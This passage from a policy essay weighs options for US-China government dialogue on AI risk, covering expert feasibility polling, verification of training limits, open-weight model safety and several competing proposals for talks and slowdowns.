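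Each expert rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for *feasibility*, the chance that a dialogue between governments would make meaningful progress, and for *value*, the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials put only two topics above 50 percent feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

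When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Combining the scores can turn a ranking upside down. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern Kimmel describes.

| Topic | Value | Feasibility | Value × feasibility | Rank by value | Rank by product |
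|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4.8 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Help with biological weapons | 4.5 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI and nuclear weapons | 4.0 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Repair of open-source software | 3.5 | 3.4 | 11.9 | 4 | 3 |

Loss of control is the most valuable topic to discuss, but it ranks last when each topic's value is multiplied by the chance that talks succeed, because talks about it would probably fail. Diplomats with only a few hours on the agenda have good reason to prefer the second ranking.

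However, the method is flawed because its scale stops at 5 and so cannot show that one danger is many times worse than another. If a feasibility score of 1 means no chance of progress and 5 means certain progress, then the chance of progress is 20 percent on loss of control and 65 percent on nuclear risk. Loss of control would still deserve first place if it mattered more than about three times as much as nuclear risk. Many of the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements might well think it does.

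The poll also had only thirteen participants. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the officials' average would rise by almost 0.6, enough to reorder several topics. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. The officials were all American, so the poll contains no official Chinese view of what is feasible. The general gap between the two groups is more believable than the exact ranking, but it could exist because the officials know better what fails or because their own failures have made them too pessimistic.

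McGuire gives a historical reason for pessimism. He writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that within nine months the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never been through such a crisis with the United States. He also says that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's collapse.

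But rivals can sometimes agree on modest rules without a near-disaster on that scale. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai brought up the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding, while expecting to remain adversaries. The agreement is a good precedent for an AI incident channel but a much weaker one for limits on training, because the navies gave up some dangerous manoeuvres but no ships.

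### Do the gains depend on trust?

Sheehan argues that dialogue can be useful even if neither side believes the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", a few hours of detailed questions will usually show the Americans whether the Chinese have thought hard about it and begun to build safeguards. Former American officials made a blunter version of this argument in July 2026, saying the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably expect to learn about the Americans too.

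Critics respond by citing the pledge that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" meant to give its companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A government could say it had not known about the hackers, or that they were seeking military secrets.

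The pledge may have done some good at first. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge. By late 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond what it allowed. An AI agreement with similar wording, such as a promise not to "knowingly" release dangerous models, would probably fail in the same way. A promise to acknowledge every warning within an hour would be harder to evade, because the sender would know at once if the other side had broken the promise.

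Limits on training are far harder to check. Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. The time *T* that a hidden cluster would need to reach that total is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u}$$

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *r* the speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed the cluster achieves in practice. An Nvidia H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, long enough for inspectors to have a fair chance of noticing.

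But Epoch's trade figures left at least 21,000 servers unaccounted for between Malaysia and China, and AI servers usually hold eight chips each. If all those servers held chips like these and were in one place, they would reach the limit in about 17 days. Neither assumption is likely to be entirely true. Still, inspectors would need to know where most of the world's advanced chips are, which nobody currently knows.

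Supporters of limits reply that governments can develop better methods of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, covers options such as mutual checks on hardware and code, and treats the degree of certainty that inspectors need as a political choice. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as a reason for hope. The experiment helped, but the treaty it served took effect only in 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it, and AI models rarely stay at the frontier for even sixteen months.

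Another worry is that talks could delay action. Kimmel notes that one or both sides may want to talk and do nothing, whether to look responsible, to fill out a thin summit document or to put off binding rules. However, talks do little harm if neither side gives anything up while they continue. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the prospect of talks does not seem to have deterred it.

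Competitors can coordinate on safety by learning about each other's methods and sharing simple warnings. Coordinating on limits would require strong verification, which nobody has yet built.

### The safety of open-weight models

Open-weight models make every form of coordination harder, and China's leading developers rely on them. Anyone who downloads the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem and think the United States and China should work on it together.

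They would not press China to publish fewer models. Chinese officials would see that as an attempt to hold back their industry in the name of safety. Such pressure would also fit poorly with American policy, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". The Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong likewise warns in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models as a threat.

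There is also a safety argument for openness. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a paper in which Zhipu, now Z.AI, presented wide access to language models as a better defence against harm than restricted access. Outside researchers can study an open model closely, and defenders can run it on their own machines when a foreign company will not serve them, as the Hugging Face case suggests. Openness works best against problems that defenders can fix, such as software flaws, which a hospital can patch within days. It helps less against a new biological virus, which cannot be patched.

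Both governments could leave most models open and ask developers not to release the weights of any model that crosses a danger threshold, especially in biology. Each has its own reasons to do this, so they could start separately, without an agreement. In 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so tests of a closed American model give a rough forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download. Sharing that forecast would help China protect its hospitals and banks.

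It is unclear whether Beijing would agree. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights, while Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. The draft export rules that followed in October could let officials hold back a dangerous model, but their published aims are to protect technology and national security.

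### McGuire's plan for narrow talks and maximum pressure

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that China then keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightens both sides. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, while holding talks limited to safety. He favours the third option and thinks the controls would work if Washington closed the loopholes, because he estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

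He accepts that the two countries share some dangers but denies that talks can now produce an effective agreement. He also rejects the idea that the gains from an agreement could make trust unnecessary, because he thinks no deal today could be verified and China would probably break one. He argues that a much larger American lead would solve both problems. China would then fear American AI and want limits on it, and it would keep to them because better American models could catch it cheating.

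Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this some support in May 2026, when he said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But Kimmel observes that China, which has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. McGuire's own account of Chinese strategists, who think the Soviet Union hurt itself by making concessions, also suggests that a weaker China would resist limits.

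Pressure may also reduce safety. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and a laboratory with more chips might train a bigger model instead of doing more testing. Still, the trade-off between pressure and safety is real, and McGuire does not address it.

### Technical exchange and safety in parallel

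MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would start with hacking, weapons and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, and they would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or limits on open-weight releases.

The Brookings paper proposed this plan partly in response to McGuire's hope for eventual constraints and partly to Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who had suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on hacking, biosecurity and military escalation. The paper argued that Triolo's idea went beyond what the next phase of talks could reasonably achieve. Two months later the governments announced an incident channel, which partly supports Triolo's ambition, but it has no published red lines, so the paper's caution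 was partly justified too.

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is close to this, and MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel." Sheehan puts more weight on decisions inside each country and thinks Americans could learn from how Chinese regulators register models and update technical standards, though not from their censorship. If Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips, he would end the talks. Both plans rely on shared dangers and safe topics, require little trust, and treat binding agreements as a bonus at most.

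The weakest part of Sheehan's argument is his claim that the United States and China will feel less pressure to race if they know more about each other's safeguards. He reasons that leaders who know nothing will assume the other side is reckless. But if American officials learn in detail that Chinese laboratories do far less testing for extreme risks, as Sheehan has said they do, some will conclude that the United States must move faster. He concedes that his approach may be insufficient.

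### The terms of Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong

Xiao divides the agenda into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society. She thinks early cooperation is most likely on misuse by criminals and terrorists, and suggests voluntary lists of infrastructure that AI should not attack and kinds of hacking that are unacceptable. For malfunctions, she proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, along with a regular technical working group. She considers the effects of AI on children, jobs and education the least sensitive subject. She also criticises her own government for not stating publicly what it wants from the talks, which has left Washington to shape much of the agenda.

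Despite her article's title, Xiao thinks the gains depend partly on trust. She writes that official talks probably need a minimum of mutual confidence to progress, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If the two sides met every two months, however, a meeting would always be near, and a pause before each one could turn into a permanent freeze on new export controls. Limiting each pause to a short, fixed period would avoid this.

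Cai supports exchanging testing methods, risk definitions and incident reports, provided that the exchange is reciprocal, has clear boundaries and includes a role for developing countries. She writes that China could not accept one country's tests as an international standard, or "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

Her terms allow parallel action and most exchanges of information, but would rule out some of the checks that a serious limit might need. This matters less for Chinese models than it seems to, because many already have public weights. The larger obstacle might be that reciprocity would require OpenAI and Anthropic to let Chinese inspectors examine their weights, which they would be extremely unlikely to do.

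### Chips for safety

Another idea is for Washington to ease its controls on advanced chips if Beijing promises stronger safety measures. Singer and Sheehan reject this, as do MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire. Sheehan argues that safety work is difficult and never finished, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly.

The trade also depends on trust more than any other exchange on offer. The United States can count the chips it delivers but cannot easily check how well a Chinese laboratory tests its models. If China broke its promise, the United States could revoke a licence, but the chips already in Chinese data centres would stay there. When Washington let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, it did so in exchange for a 25 percent tariff and obtained no known promise on AI safety.

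Graylin suggests a smaller and more reversible trade. The people he met in Shanghai asked most often for the removal of Chinese companies from American control lists. He would try this conditionally with a few non-sensitive companies, which Washington could put back on the list within days. He would add a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. Graylin acknowledges the sceptics' point that Beijing gives up little by making such gestures, but thinks they should be compared with having no arrangement at all.

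### A coordinated slowdown

Some Californian AI leaders and employees want to slow the technology's development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP proposes using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and to prepare verification methods.

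Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf is more suspicious, because Anthropic was ahead commercially at the time and might benefit from a slowdown.

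The same essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to close off smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This reaction was predictable, because a Chinese official asked to slow down by people who also want to take away China's chips will probably conclude that the purpose is to keep China behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a deeper contradiction: if AI may soon escape human control, it is not obvious that the leading country would control it.

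A slowdown binding both countries would require all four premises to hold, including the first in its strongest form, because the main reason to slow down is fear of losing control. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept such a deal and mentions Plan A, a scenario that includes declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029.

The table sets out what each proposal assumes.

| Proposal | Form of coordination | What it needs most | What it doubts or rejects |
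|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire: narrow talks with maximum pressure | Limits, but only later | A much larger American lead | That talks can succeed now, or that gains can do without trust |
| MacCarthy and Schonander: technical exchange | Information | Topics that do not help a rival | That talks can soon produce limits |
| Sheehan: safety in parallel | Parallel action, some information | A shared danger that each side takes seriously | That binding agreements are possible now |
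| Xiao: talks by type of risk | Information, voluntary limits | Progress on misuse by criminals and terrorists | That talks can do wholly without trust |
| Cai: reciprocity and boundaries | Information | Equal treatment | Intrusive inspection |
| Chips for safety | A trade of chips for promises | Promises that Washington can check | Nothing, so it fails if any premise does |
| Coordinated slowdown | Limits | All four premises | Nothing, so it fails if any premise does |

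American companies could slow down somewhat without China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legally requiring frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With a lead of four to eight months, the United States could wait once and remain ahead. Two waits of 90 days would take six months, which could use up most or all of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might not, because some of their progress comes from following and copying American models, so an American delay would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much.
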